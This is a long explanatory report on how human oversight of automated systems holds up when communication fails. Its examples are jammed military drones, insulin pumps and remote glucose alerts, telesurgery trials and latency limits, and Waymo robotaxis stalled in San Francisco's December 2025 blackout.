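In Zaporizhzhia the Russian operators seem to have limited both the place and the type of target, and a small drone cannot fly for long. Three people still died, because the place was a petrol station in a city. Whoever chose it is more to blame than the software. A pilot with a perfect link might have steered round the building and hit the propane tanks, perhaps killing more people. But a pilot could also have seen the people nearby and turned away, which nobody could do under the reported design.

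In Gwara Media's *Russia outperforms Ukraine in AI-driven drone warfare, expert says* (2026), Beskrestnov described an even looser order to fly in a certain direction and attack the first warehouse that looks like the one in a picture. Such an order includes no information about who is inside.

Advance limits therefore resolve the dilemma only in some places. They are convincing for a short search for tanks or radars in an area that civilians have left. In a town, or on a road that civilians use, a military that wants meaningful control has to let some jammed drones fail and some targets escape. Those losses matter to an army under attack, but cables, relays and earlier lock-on can reduce them without letting software choose the target.

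### When contact comes back

Jamming often stops and starts, so designers also need a rule for when the signal returns. Burak Oktenli, an independent researcher writing for the Modern War Institute at West Point, asks what evidence a weapon should need before it regains a permission it has lost. By permission he means an action the software may carry out without fresh human input.

In his example, a drone loses its data link and reliable navigation, and its software correctly withdraws permission to attack. Then the link briefly returns, or the camera gets a steady view for a few seconds. If the software restores permission at the first good reading, the enemy can control when the drone may fire by switching a jammer on and off.

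Oktenli's answer is "Contract immediately, but recover deliberately." A thermostat may similarly turn the heating on at 19 degrees and off at 21 so that it does not keep switching around 20. For a weapon, recovery could require sustained good readings, confirmation from an independent sensor, new approval from an operator, or a combination of these. The permission should also lapse if the target track or the software version changes before the weapon fires. Oktenli wants testers to attack this recovery rule with pulsed jamming, and lawyers to review it before anyone uses the weapon.

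He anticipates the objection that an enemy will jam continuously to create a safe area. He replies that a drone that loses permission to attack can still navigate, follow a target, relay data or return. The drone remains useful, but it can't attack a tank beside the jammer.

Slow recovery, if it relies on a waiting period alone, also makes drones vulnerable to short bursts of jamming. Suppose a drone needs ten seconds of clear signal before it may attack again. A jammer that transmits for half a second every nine seconds will keep it from attacking, and will be harder to find because it is silent about 94 per cent of the time.

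New approval from an operator could work better here, because the gaps between bursts of jamming last eight and a half seconds. A drone with terminal guidance needs no link once the operator has marked the target. CSIS reports signal delays of two to three seconds, which would leave the operator about six seconds to judge the image. That may be enough to recognise a tank the crew was already following, but it is very little time to decide whether an unfamiliar van is carrying soldiers.

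## Insulin pumps and remote patient alarms

An insulin pump that loses contact has no fallback as simple as a drone abandoning its attack or a factory arm halting between crates. Its wearer needs a little insulin at every hour of the day, and too much can kill them.

People with type 1 diabetes make almost no insulin, the hormone that moves glucose (sugar) out of the blood into cells. Automated insulin delivery takes over part of the dosing. A sensor under the skin measures glucose, typically every five minutes, and sends each reading by short-range radio. An algorithm predicts where glucose is heading and adjusts the pump's background dose. In most systems the patient must still enter each meal and order the larger dose that goes with it.

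The overseer is usually the patient, sometimes joined by a parent or a school nurse. Gaube and colleagues use insulin delivery as one of four worked examples of their oversight framework. Overseers watch the glucose trend and the insulin already given, compare both with how the patient feels, and can override a dose or switch the automation off. This oversight depends on an accurate sensor, a radio signal and charged batteries. It also depends on a person who is not worn out by constant alarms and who will trust symptoms such as shaking hands over a reassuring glucose reading.

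### What needs the internet

Dosing can run without the internet. The Omnipod 5, a small pump that sticks to the skin, has its dosing algorithm on the pump itself, according to a clearance document from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA, 2025). Dexcom's G7, a common glucose sensor, can send readings through the cloud to other companies' software. But according to FDA records republished by the consultancy Innolitics, automated insulin delivery systems should not use that route.

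A parent who is at work, or asleep down the corridor, depends on a longer chain. The sensor sends its reading to the child's phone, the phone sends it to the maker's servers, and the servers forward it to the parent's phone. In a typical system, the functions divide like this:

| Function | Internet | Short-range link | What remains if both fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preset background dose | Not needed | Not needed | The pump continues it |
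| Automatic changes to the dose | Not needed | Sensor to pump | The preset dose |
| Patient's readings and glucose alarms | Not needed | Sensor to phone or pump | A finger-prick blood test |
| Ordering a meal dose | Not needed | Phone to pump, if the pump has no buttons | A syringe or insulin pen |
| Carer's readings and alerts | Needed | Sensor to patient's phone | A visit or a telephone call |

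Designs differ in where the alarms sound. According to the FDA's *510(k) Clearance Letter* (2026), Medtronic's low-glucose software has no screen of its own, so users manage its settings and alarms on the pump or in a phone app. A patient who gets alarms only on a phone can miss them if its battery dies while the pump keeps dosing.

### When the readings stop

Too much insulin lowers blood glucose, sometimes within an hour, and can cause confusion, seizures and unconsciousness. Without insulin, glucose rises and the body starts to burn fat, which releases acids into the blood. This condition, diabetic ketoacidosis, usually takes hours to develop and can be fatal. Pump users have little insulin left in their bodies soon after delivery stops, because pumps normally deliver only fast-acting insulin.

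A hypothetical patient needs one unit of insulin an hour to keep glucose steady, and each extra unit lowers it by 50 milligrams per decilitre (mg/dL). After a large meal, the patient's glucose is 250, well above the healthy range of roughly 70 to 140, and the algorithm is giving three units an hour when the sensor fails. If the pump continues at that rate for four hours, it delivers eight units too many, enough to lower glucose by 400 mg/dL, which is more than the patient has. If the pump stops, the patient goes four units short and glucose rises by 200, to 450. If it reverts to its preset rate of one unit an hour, glucose stays near 250, which is unhealthy but tolerable for an evening. Real algorithms cap their doses and insulin acts gradually, so this calculation exaggerates how quickly harm occurs, but it shows why designers reject both stopping the pump and continuing at the last rate.

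The Omnipod 5's design follows this reasoning. After 20 minutes without sensor data, the pump gives no more than the preset background dose, according to the FDA summary on Innolitics. The wait does little harm. At three units an hour, the invented patient would receive about two-thirds of a unit too much in that time, enough to lower blood glucose by some 33 mg/dL. A much shorter wait would make the pump change modes whenever the radio missed a reading or two. The cap may leave the patient with too little insulin, but this is the sensible way to err because the pump can give more later and cannot remove what it has already delivered.

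The pump resumes full automation when it receives a valid sensor reading. Burak Oktenli advises nearly the opposite for weapons, which is to withdraw permission at once and restore it slowly. A pump can resume quickly because no enemy is switching the sensor's signal on and off to trick it, and every extra hour on the preset dose means worse treatment. The danger is that the sensor may come back with a plausible but wrong number. For example, a patient who lies on the sensor while asleep can cause a false low glucose reading.

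The preset dose lets the patient and the clinic exercise control in advance. It suits an ordinary night but not a fever, a long run or a high-carbohydrate meal, so it only gives someone time to step in. That person tests a drop of blood with a finger-prick meter and works out a dose by hand. The meter is an unusually good backup because it shares no component with the sensor, the phone or the pump.

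*Can Computing Systems Eventually Disappear?* (2026), a long-term study of people who use diabetes devices, notes that earlier research mostly covered particular periods of use. It therefore remains unclear whether years of smooth operation erode a patient's readiness to question a reading or to act when the protection fails.

Gaube and colleagues describe what happens when oversight becomes infeasible in air traffic control, where many organisations keep basic backup systems that do just enough to land every aircraft. They give no matching account for insulin, but the worst case is easy to identify. The brain runs on glucose, so severely low blood sugar disables the patient just when they need to intervene. At night, the patient may never wake up enough to hear the alarm. This shared dependence lies in the patient's own body, so a better pump can't remove it, but having a second person respond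 can, provided the alarm reaches them.

### What the rules require of pumps

The US FDA's *Classification of the Alternate Controller Enabled Infusion Pump* (2022) covers pumps that receive commands from other devices. It requires makers to design these pumps to keep therapy safe both when the connection fails and when it is restored, and gives returning to a preprogrammed safe rate as an example.

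Restoring a pump's connection can be as dangerous as losing it. If a patient orders six units for dinner and the link drops before the pump confirms, the phone cannot determine whether the pump received the order. Sending it again might double the dose, which would lower the hypothetical patient's glucose by an unwanted 300 mg/dL, while not sending it might leave the meal uncovered. Engineers can solve this by numbering each order so that the pump rejects a repeat. Under the FDA's rule, makers must test such events and show that the pump handles them properly. The pump must also log each lost and restored connection, along with doses, commands and alarms.

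The FDA's *Classification of the Interoperable Automated Glycemic Controller* (2022) places similar duties on makers of dosing algorithms. It also requires makers of wireless systems to state on the label the connection quality their product needs. These duties reduce the risk but don't remove it. Health Data Management's *FDA clears interoperable automated glycemic controller* reported that when the agency authorised the first such algorithm in 2019, it warned that lost communication could still lead to incorrect insulin delivery.

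Neither rule sets a numerical limit, such as how many minutes a pump may wait before falling back. FDA reviewers instead judge each maker's evidence, which is reasonable because patients' insulin needs vary so much. The rules are still stricter about pumps losing contact than the Pentagon's current directive is about weapons losing contact, because they address that failure specifically and require test results for it.

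The FDA requires makers to prove that the pump itself detects hazards such as a blocked tube within a "clinically relevant timeframe". A blockage defeats the fallback because the pump may keep recording a background dose that never reaches the body. IEC 60601-1-8, the international standard for medical alarm systems, covers alarms sent to another room. The remote part must either raise its own alarm if the connection fails or carry a warning that people should not rely on it, which would not alert a sleeping parent.

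### Three nights without alerts

Dexcom's Follow app shows a carer someone else's glucose readings and sounds an alert when they go too high or too low. O'Connor (2019) reported in The New York Times that the service failed for thousands of people around midnight on Friday 29 November 2019. Dexcom announced late on Monday that it had restored "near normal performance", but a brief new disruption followed early on Tuesday (MedTech Dive, 2019). The first failure therefore lasted almost three days, though some users got their service back sooner.

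The patients' own monitors kept working throughout, but carers lost the readings and alerts, and many found out only when they woke on Saturday. Pedersen (2019) reports that Dexcom learned early that morning that some followers were receiving nothing. According to MedCity News, the app might show a "server error" message, but carers had to open it to see that. A night without alerts normally means that nothing is wrong, so parents who relied on the alerts to wake them had no warning that the system had failed.

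Becker's Hospital Review's *Dexcom took hours to alert diabetic patients their glucose monitors weren't working* quotes a mother who said, "We didn't get any alerts, and that's really dangerous." She added that her son could have died in his sleep. ASweetLife's *The Dexcom Follow App Crash, and the Ensuing Outrage* quotes calls for more redundancy, but also a calmer parent who was glad that "only the follow app" had stopped.

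Dexcom blamed a server overload, saying in a statement quoted by Mukherjee (2019) that an unexpected problem had generated a "massive backlog" that its system could not handle. A week later, MedTech Dive reported that the underlying cause was still unclear. According to a CNBC report reproduced in Awesome Capital's *Dexcom* (2019), the company's technology chief admitted that the failure had surprised Dexcom and that it was poorly equipped to tell users about it. Its chief executive, Kevin Sayer, apologised publicly two weeks after the outage (Crotti, 2019, *Dexcom CEO apologizes for remote monitoring outage*).

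Unlike a failed phone, a failed server cuts off every family on the same night. As an invented example, suppose 100,000 children each have dangerously low blood sugar on one night in 20. A three-night outage would then mean 15,000 episodes with no alert to a parent who is away. If the bedside alarm woke someone nine times out of ten, 1,500 episodes would still go unanswered. News reports from the time do not establish that the real outage injured anyone.

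Follow has since failed in ways that were harder to spot. On 27 January 2023, carers who opened the app saw current readings, but alerts arrived at least two hours late, according to the company notice copied in IsDown's *Outage in Dexcom* (2023). A parent who checked the app before going to bed would have concluded that everything worked. Pingoru's *Dexcom incident* (2023) shows another incident that stayed open on Dexcom's status page for 38 days in late 2023. The notice mentioned only "some customers", so the incident's length is a poor guide to how many families lost alerts, or for how long.

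The most useful safeguard here is a heartbeat check that runs on the carer's own phone and sounds an alarm when no reading has arrived for, say, half an hour. Even this would not have sounded in January 2023 if readings were still reaching the phone, so the maker would also need to send regular test alerts along the same path as the real ones. Both measures cause false alarms, such as when a child's battery is flat or the child sleeps over in a house with poor reception, and parents who get too many will turn the warning off.

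### One faulty update, hundreds of hospitals

Hospitals also watch patients remotely, usually from a central station that collects readings from bedside monitors. On 19 July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike released a faulty update that crashed Windows computers around the world. Jeffrey Tully and colleagues estimated the effect on American hospitals in a 2025 study in JAMA Network Open.

Fierce Healthcare's *CrowdStrike IT outage disrupted digital services at hundreds of hospitals, study estimates* reports that researchers probed hospitals' internet-facing systems from outside at regular intervals and noted which ones stopped responding. These systems included the standard connections for exchanging health records. At least 759 hospitals had some disruption, and more than a fifth of the outages involved patient-facing services.

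This method can cover a whole country without waiting for hospitals to report their own failures. But it can't show why a connection stopped responding, so some of the outages may have had other causes. It also can't show whether anyone needed the service at the time. The larger problem for patient monitoring is that a central station on a hospital's internal network would not normally respond to a probe from outside, even when it is working. The count could therefore miss a ward where every monitoring screen failed and include a hospital that lost only a web portal. Although the count is strong evidence that hospitals share dependencies on a large scale, it can't reliably show how many nurses lost access to their patients' monitoring data.

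Hospital staff have local control. Bedside monitors can usually sound their own alarms, and nurses can walk from room to room, although a ward that relies on one person at a central screen may not have enough staff to do this. Staff can also record patient information on paper. Two years after the outage, Healthcare Brew described clinicians at Mass General Brigham, a hospital group in Boston, having to do so when the computers are down. Hospitals can rehearse this during planned downtime. A hospital that plans to send patients to a neighbour instead should first check whether the neighbour runs the same software.

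### Is a remote alarm only an extra?

The FDA had set out its position on apps like Follow before the 2019 outage, though it is unclear whether it commented publicly that year. *Classification of the Continuous Glucose Monitor Secondary Display* (2017) defines a carer's app as a secondary display, while the patient's own device remains the main source of readings and alarms. The rule requires protection against unauthorised access to data, a label warning against choosing doses from the app, and a statement on the label that the app does not replace the self-monitoring a doctor has advised. It sets no minimum for how often alerts must arrive and no deadline for the maker to disclose an outage.

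There is a good case for this light treatment. The main alarm kept working in 2019, which the FDA's scheme relies on. Before such apps existed, parents had no remote alert. Strict requirements might have delayed the app or raised its price. Instead, the FDA authorised the first version in January 2015, 39 days after Dexcom applied. An imperfect second alarm is better than none, as long as people don't change their behaviour because they have it.

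Suppose a father used to get up at two every morning to check on his daughter, and caught half of the dangerous lows that her own alarm failed to resolve. He then installs an app that works on 99 per cent of nights and, on those nights, alerts him to 95 per cent of such lows. It catches about 94 per cent overall, so he is right to stop getting up. The app would have to fail on nearly half of all nights before his old habit protected her better. But during an outage he catches none of these lows, and his daughter is less safe than she was before he installed the app. If he knew about the outage, he could get up at two and catch half of them again.

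In its 2017 rule, the FDA did foresee a kind of over-reliance, in which a person with diabetes depends too much on "followers", and it responded with the label about self-monitoring. That makes sense for an adult who has grown lazy about checking, but it does little for a four-year-old, who would not self-monitor anyway. Gaube and colleagues observe that carers may be the primary operators when the patient is a child. In such families, the carer is the only person able to act, though the FDA's scheme places them second.

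The FDA's description of the app has since moved closer to how families use it. The current rule, reproduced in CustomsMobile's *Continuous glucose monitor secondary alarm system*, calls it an alarm that enables "immediate awareness for potential clinical intervention" and helps ensure safety. But the rule now generally lets makers sell such products without prior FDA review. The FDA's *Product Classification* still describes the alert as secondary and the device as not life-sustaining, though makers must follow the usual manufacturing quality rules.

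As an extra, a remote alarm can reasonably work less often than the main safeguard, since even a mediocre one saves lives. But it should not be allowed to fail without alerting the people who have arranged their nights around it, especially when its maker sells it as a reason to buy the system. Parents can also make a crude backup by leaving an ordinary baby monitor beside the child's phone, so that the main alarm reaches their bedroom without passing through Dexcom.

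## Surgery performed over a network

On 7 September 2001, the French surgeon Jacques Marescaux and his team in New York removed the gallbladder of a 68-year-old woman in Strasbourg. They controlled a robot called ZEUS over a private line with an average delay of 155 milliseconds. Surgeons in Hamilton, Ontario, later carried out 22 remote operations on patients in North Bay, about 400 km to the north. All of these operations succeeded, according to *Social implementation of a remote surgery system in Japan*, but the network lines available then were too expensive or too unreliable for wider use, and research stalled for years. Faster networks and new robots have since revived it.

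The surgeon sits at a console with hand controls and a three-dimensional view from a camera inside the patient. Sensors measure each hand movement, the network carries the measurements to the patient's hospital, and robotic arms repeat the movement with small instruments. The camera's video travels back to the console. A team beside the patient gives the anaesthetic, changes the instruments and talks to the surgeon.

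An insulin pump can continue at a preset dose when it loses contact. A surgical robot of this kind has no similar fallback, because a person controls every movement over the network. A complete break in the link is at least obvious, since the picture freezes or the instruments stop following the surgeon's hands.

### The first randomised trial

Wang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of urological telesurgery compared with local surgery*, randomly assigned 72 patients at five Chinese hospitals to remote or local robotic surgery. The patients needed either a cancerous prostate or part of a kidney removed. In the remote group, surgeon and patient were 1,000 to 2,800 km apart. The average round-trip delay was 20 to 48 ms, depending on the route, and the video lost hardly any frames.

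Nine patients withdrew. All 32 remote operations that went ahead succeeded, as did 30 of the 31 local ones. An operation counted as a success if it followed the planned steps with no change of method, no postponement because of a fault, and no serious injury to a large blood vessel or nearby organ. A backup console stood in the patient's operating room, but no local surgeon had to use it. The local operation that failed was postponed for three days because equipment crushed one of the robot's cables before the patient was ready for anaesthesia.

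The result is encouraging, but it doesn't show that takeovers are rare. Even if a local surgeon had to take over in one remote operation in eleven, there would be about a one in twenty chance of seeing no takeovers in 32 operations. The researchers designed the trial to show only that remote surgery's success rate was no more than ten percentage points lower than local surgery's. They chose this wide margin themselves because they had no earlier trial to guide them. The surgical teams also judged their own success, though against criteria fixed beforehand.

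The conditions were also favourable. Every surgeon had done more than 500 robotic operations, and engineers checked the dedicated lines in advance. A small hospital on an ordinary connection could have worse results.

### Two loose cables

The connection did fail in two smaller studies. Liao, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Feasibility and safety of remote robotic hepatectomy*, describe six liver operations with the surgeon in Wuhan and the patients 1,200 km away in Guiyang. During the last one, a network cable came loose and the operation stopped for about three minutes. The surgeon then finished it remotely.

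The other break happened in São Paulo, between two hospitals only 5 km apart. Artifon, Kfouri and colleagues (2026) report five operations in *Clinical application of robotic telesurgery in the Brazilian public health system*. Near the end of the first, a prostate removal, a cable at the patient's side came loose and disconnected the console from the robot. The surgeon at the bedside took over and finished in about ten minutes, without complications. During the fourth, the patient's hospital briefly lost power, but its backup supply kept the robot running.

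Surgeons in the three studies performed 43 remote operations. In two of them, the surgeon lost contact, and a local surgeon had to finish one. The patients were carefully chosen and the teams well prepared, so these figures are a poor guide to routine practice. But the São Paulo case shows that a second long-distance line does not prevent every failure. The network between the hospitals worked throughout, but a local cable was loose, and a spare line that ended at the same cable would not have helped. Artifon and colleagues want hospitals to check and duplicate the local cabling as carefully as the network.

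### How much delay is too much?

A link can also be too slow even when every part of it works. The surgeon sees where the tissue was a moment ago, and the instrument responds to the surgeon's movements after a further delay.

In *Maximum acceptable communication delay for the realization of telesurgery*, Nankaku, Tokunaga and colleagues (2022) tested 34 people, from medical students to experienced robotic surgeons, on four tasks with a surgical robot, such as moving rings from one set of rods to another. The target swayed 12 times a minute to imitate how organs move with breathing and heartbeat. A network simulator and the video equipment added total delays of 70 to 300 ms.

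The ring task took 40.7 seconds with no delay, 47.0 seconds at 70 ms and 58.7 seconds at 150 ms. Times at 70 and 100 ms did not differ significantly. Mistakes rose steeply only between 200 and 300 ms, perhaps because people slowed down to stay accurate. The researchers concluded that delays of up to 100 ms may be acceptable. But participants always went through the delays in increasing order, so practice may have hidden some of the harm. The delays were also constant, while delays on a real network can fluctuate.

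Other studies have found longer delays tolerable. Asif, Javaid and colleagues (2026), in *Latency thresholds in telesurgery*, summarise simulator studies in which performance held up at delays below 200 ms, remained mostly workable at about 300 ms, and fell sharply beyond 500 to 700 ms. They warn that enthusiasm for remote surgery is greater than the evidence from real networks supports. In a stitching test reported in *Enhancing telesurgical safety with predictive digital twin synchronization*, tissue tore in 2 of 15 stitches at 600 ms and 7 of 15 at 900 ms. With assistance from a predictive computer model, there were no tears at 600 ms and three at 900 ms.

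Wang and colleagues' figures of 20 to 48 ms cover only the network, while Nankaku and colleagues also counted the time to compress and decompress the video, so the two sets of figures are not directly comparable. Liao and colleagues, who used the same model of robot as the Chinese trial, measured 18 to 30 ms for that step. Adding it would put the trial's longest route at roughly 66 to 78 ms, still under 100 ms.

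Keeping the delay to 100 ms may be physically impossible between continents. Light in glass fibre travels about 200 km per millisecond, so a signal needs at least 140 ms for a round trip of 28,000 km. *The Path to Global Equity in Surgical Care* describes operations over that distance between Asia and the Middle East, with an average delay of 164 ms. The local surgeon never had to take over. This suggests that 100 ms is a cautious limit, though a handful of successful operations can't establish a safe limit.

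A gradual rise in delay is harder to notice than a frozen picture. *Telemedicine and 5G Technologies* reports that the standard way to measure network delay is to time a small packet of data there and back, but that the tool is awkward for people without technical training. One research team built a monitoring system that surgeons and nurses could use instead. In São Paulo, the surgeon noted the delay once, at the end of each operation, and otherwise judged by feel whether the link was good enough.

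### When the link fails

The simplest rule for when contact is lost is that the robot holds still. That is sensible for a few seconds, but some patients cannot wait much longer. To remove part of a kidney, surgeons usually clamp the artery that feeds it. In the Chinese trial's remote group, the kidney typically went without blood for 16 minutes. If the robot froze during that time, the damage to the kidney would continue. Regaining contact is also hazardous, because the surgeon's hands may have moved in the meantime and the instruments must not jump to catch up.

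The most detailed professional rules are in Japan's *Clinical practice guidelines for telesurgery, 2nd Edition* (Mori, Hirano and colleagues, 2026), written for the Japan Surgical Society. Several of its contributors had also worked on the delay experiment. The guidelines limit the combined delay from network and video processing to 100 ms. They call for robots that can cope with late, lost or jumbled signals, and for hospitals to confirm that the robot behaves properly when a line drops, switches or comes back. Staff in the two operating rooms must be able to see and speak to each other over a separate line.

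A second line for the robot itself, ideally from a different company, is only "desirable", but the local team must be able to finish the operation alone, and the hospital must have the staff and equipment to do so by another method, such as open surgery. These priorities are right because a spare line helps with some network faults, while a capable surgeon at the bedside can deal with almost any fault, including a broken robot.

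The guidelines also make the local surgeon or staff responsible for deciding when to stop working remotely. In São Paulo, that decision depended mainly on the remote surgeon's judgement. The Japanese arrangement is safer when the link fails completely, because the remote surgeon may then be unable to see the patient or tell anyone to take over. When the link is only slow, though, the remote surgeon is likely to notice the problem first and needs to tell the local team.

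Most of these rules are advice that the society offers hospitals as a reference, even where the guidelines use the word "must". Some have legal force, since Japanese law requires an approved robot and makes hospitals review remote surgery as a particularly difficult new technique. Japan does not currently allow remote operations without a surgeon at the patient's hospital.

In *A proposed ethical framework for informed consent in elective robotic telesurgery*, Frenkel, Covas Moschovas and colleagues (2026) wrote in March that only China used remote surgery outside clinical trials. Elsewhere, much depends on the rules of individual studies. They also point out that medical authorities have no power over a surgeon licensed abroad. The first remote operation between two American hospitals, a prostate removal in Florida on 25 October, was part of a study authorised by the FDA, and a qualified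 surgeon was in the room with the patient (ABC News, *Doctor performs surgery on patient at hospital 35 miles away using robotics*, 2026).

### Why operate remotely if a surgeon must be there anyway?

Supporters promote remote surgery as a way to reach places that lack surgeons. If a qualified surgeon must always stand by, remote surgery cannot reach the places that need it most. Even showpiece operations have kept a surgeon at the patient's side. ERUS, the European robotic urology section, reported that when a surgeon in London operated on a patient in Aalst, Belgium, in 2025, a colleague was in the operating theatre as backup. The South China Morning Post described a similar arrangement for an operation directed from Rome on a patient in China.

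The surgeon at the bedside need not be as skilled as the one operating remotely. Frenkel and colleagues cite estimates that a surgeon becomes competent at robotic bowel surgery after about 13 cases but needs 85 to more than 100 to master it. A hospital may therefore have someone who can finish an operation safely but would not be the best person to perform all of it. In a project in Angola, the surgeon at the bedside can complete a prostate removal by open surgery if the robot fails. The patient gets an expert without travelling abroad, and a reasonable substitute if the connection fails.

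Remote advice needs even less from the network. An expert watches the video and guides a local surgeon, who makes every movement. If the connection fails, the surgeon loses the advice but is still there to operate. The Japanese guidelines set no strict delay limit for this and cite an American surgical society's recommendation of 450 ms.

Neither arrangement helps a hospital with no surgeon at all. The most promising proposal for such a hospital is a less specialised team that can make the patient safe without finishing the operation. The team might stop the bleeding, remove the instruments, close the wound and arrange a transfer. Whether this is good enough depends on the operation. Withdrawing a catheter from a stroke patient may leave the patient roughly as ill as before, but stopping halfway through dividing a liver leaves the patient in far more danger than if the operation had never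 begun.

Stroke is also where the need for remote surgery is most urgent. *Haptic Feedback Reduces Telesurgery Operators’ Reaction Times Compared to Conventional Stimulation* reports that about 335,000 Americans a year have a stroke caused by a blocked large artery, but only 311 US centres could remove the clot in 2022. The Tico Times' *Panama Remote Robotic Stroke Procedure Drawing International Attention* (2026) reports hopes that remote treatment could serve hospitals without a specialist in the procedure. In the Panamanian case, the surgeon was in the town of Santiago and the patient was more than 200 km away in Panama City.

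The chairman of XCath, the robot's maker, said the patient could not otherwise have received the treatment. But MedTech Dive reports that a local neurosurgeon was with the patient. Both may be true, because not every neurosurgeon is trained to remove clots through a catheter. If so, the operation came close to the proposed model, though few hospitals without a stroke specialist will have a neurosurgeon available.

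How strict the bedside requirement should be depends on what would happen to the patient otherwise. Suppose that 50 of every 100 stroke patients at an isolated hospital die or become severely disabled without clot removal. With remote treatment, the number falls to 35 if the link holds but rises to 60 if it breaks midway and nobody on the spot can finish. Remote treatment is then better than no treatment if the link breaks in fewer than 60 per cent of operations. If a helicopter could take the same patients to a specialist centre, where 40 would die or become severely disabled, remote treatment would be better only if the link broke in fewer than 20 per cent.

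Someone with prostate cancer can usually wait and travel to a specialist, so even a small chance of being left mid-operation without a surgeon is hard to justify. The bedside requirement is therefore right for planned surgery. For emergencies in places with no better option, regulators could reasonably accept a team that can make the patient safe but not finish the operation, provided the operation allows this and the team's ability to do it has been tested.

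### What patients should know

The Japanese guidelines require the local doctor to tell patients that a surgeon elsewhere will perform part of the operation and see their medical information, and that the local team can safely continue if the equipment fails. In São Paulo, the consent form also described the procedure as experimental, listed the network failures that could lead the local team to take over, and told patients they could choose conventional surgery instead.

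Before patients can rely on the local surgeon as a backup, they also need to know how often that surgeon has done the operation and by what method. In a survey of experts that Frenkel and colleagues cite, 90 per cent agreed that local surgeons should disclose the limits of their expertise. Frenkel and colleagues also recommend a video meeting with the remote surgeon, followed by a second conversation before the patient signs.

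They go too far in warning that consent is only an "illusion" when the patient has no reasonable local alternative. Patients can understand and refuse the only treatment on offer, and many have to make that decision in emergencies. But patients without an alternative are easier to persuade, so the surgeon who hopes to operate should not be their only source of advice. The nine people who withdrew from the Chinese trial had more freedom, and most chose an operation with the American da Vinci robot instead. Wang and colleagues attribute the withdrawals to a lack of confidence in Chinese-made robots and remote surgery.

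## Robotaxis waiting for human answers: San Francisco, December 2025

A remote surgeon has one patient at a time, but the people who help robotaxis, or driverless taxis, share a whole fleet, which works only while few cars need help at once. On Saturday 20 December 2025, a fire at an electricity substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco and knocked out traffic lights across the city. Cars run by Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, stopped at junctions and in traffic lanes, and many stayed there until a person answered a question.

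### A person who answers but does not drive

Waymo's software does all the driving. When it cannot determine how to proceed, the car sends a request to a remote team, according to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies*. A team member advises on the safest action, and the car normally continues driving.

California's Department of Motor Vehicles, which issues permits for these cars, distinguishes remote assistance from remote driving. Under its *Order to Adopt*, a set of rules for test vehicles, a remote assistant gives a car information, advice or a new goal, while a remote driver steers, brakes or accelerates it in real time.

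Remote assistance can work over a much poorer connection than remote surgery, where a delay of a fifth of a second can cause mistakes. The car avoids collisions on its own while it waits, so an answer that takes half a minute usually does no harm. One person can therefore serve many cars. KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* reports that in March 2026 Waymo had 70 remote operators, some as far away as the Philippines, for about 3,000 cars nationwide.

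But an assistant has less power over the car than a driver does. The car's software may reject the assistant's advice, and Smith's *On Waymo's Traffic Jams* raises the possibility that this happened in San Francisco. If the software classifies every option the assistant proposes as unsafe, the car stays where it is, even if the assistant can see the junction and replies immediately.

### What Waymo said and what the city found

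Three days after the blackout, Waymo published its explanation in *Autonomously navigating the real world*. Its cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, and they crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that Saturday. But sometimes a car asks a person to confirm its choice first. Waymo had introduced these checks as a precaution when it was starting out, and they had worked in smaller outages. This time the checks led to a "concentrated spike" in requests, a backlog, and delays that added to the congestion.

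City officials described the consequences in more detail at a hearing on 2 March 2026. According to SFCTA, San Francisco's county transportation authority, at least three Waymo cars directly hindered emergency services, delaying an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocking firefighters on their way to two fires. One was the substation fire that had started the blackout.

The authority says that more than 1,500 robotaxis stalled. Waymo had only about 1,000 in the city, by Axios' count, so the figure probably counts some cars more than once. The Voice of San Francisco counts stoppages rather than cars and reports almost 1,600. KQED says each lasted two minutes or more. In about 63 cases, someone had to fetch the car or move it by hand, and first responders did this at least twice.

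Emergency staff could call a Waymo hotline to ask for a car to be moved. They made 31 calls that day, according to KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures*, and one dispatcher spent 53 minutes on hold. Waymo told the hearing that the surge in requests from cars had also slowed its answers to the hotline. The overload that stranded the cars therefore also made it harder for the city to get them moved.

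Waymo stopped its service on Saturday evening and resumed on Sunday afternoon. It says it paused as officials were urging residents to stay off the streets. Mayor Daniel Lurie told reporters he had called Waymo's chief executive to ask for the cars' removal after hearing that they were blocking emergency vehicles. Both accounts may be true, but Lurie's suggests that Waymo needed prompting.

Before Waymo published its explanation, Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune that the jam looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a software fault in the cars. He thought Waymo could not handle so many requests at once and should have suspended service as soon as the trouble began.

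### Did the mobile network fail?

Axios reported that the blackout also knocked out mobile phone networks and that experts suspected the cars had lost contact with their remote team. Smith listed lost wireless contact as one possible cause, along with rejected advice and poor management of the queue. Waymo's published explanation does not mention mobile networks.

Most of the evidence points to the backlog rather than an area-wide network failure. Someone had to fetch or move the car in only about 63 of the 1,500 or more stoppages, so the great majority of cars drove off again. Waymo also says it directed its fleet to pull over and brought the cars back in waves, which it could do only with cars it could reach. An area-wide failure would have left many more cars needing a tow.

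A patchy network is harder to rule out, because a request that gets through on the third attempt looks much like one that has waited in a queue. If all 70 operators had been on duty and had needed 30 seconds per request, they could have answered 8,400 requests in an hour, more than the number of dark signals the cars crossed that whole day. Either far fewer operators were working, or each answer took much longer, or something else, such as a patchy network, delayed the requests.

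On the public evidence, overload was the main cause of the delays, and mobile networks may have made them worse. Waymo's records could confirm or refute this if they show when each request left a car, when it reached an operator and when the answer arrived. Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026) reports that at a state regulators' conference in January, the company declined to give even a timeline or the number of stalled cars, citing trade secrets.

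### How a queue gets out of hand

If a remote centre has ten staff and each takes 30 seconds to answer a request, together they can answer 20 requests a minute.

On an ordinary day, 8 requests arrive each minute. Telephone engineers have long used a formula by the Danish mathematician Agner Erlang to estimate waiting times in such systems. If requests arrive at random and answers take 30 seconds on average, the formula implies that fewer than one request in a hundred waits. Even at 18 requests a minute, when the staff are busy 90 per cent of the time, the average wait is about 20 seconds.

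In a blackout, 30 requests arrive each minute. The staff still answer 20, so the backlog grows by 10 a minute. After half an hour, 300 cars are waiting, and the newest of them will wait 15 minutes for an answer.

The network delivers each request, the screens are accurate, and the staff are alert and competent. But requests are arriving faster than the staff can answer them, so by the time someone answers the newest one, the car will have been blocking a junction for a quarter of an hour. The overseers have lost control of the fleet even though every component works. A manager who judged the centre by its average day would rate it excellent, although its availability when needed is poor.

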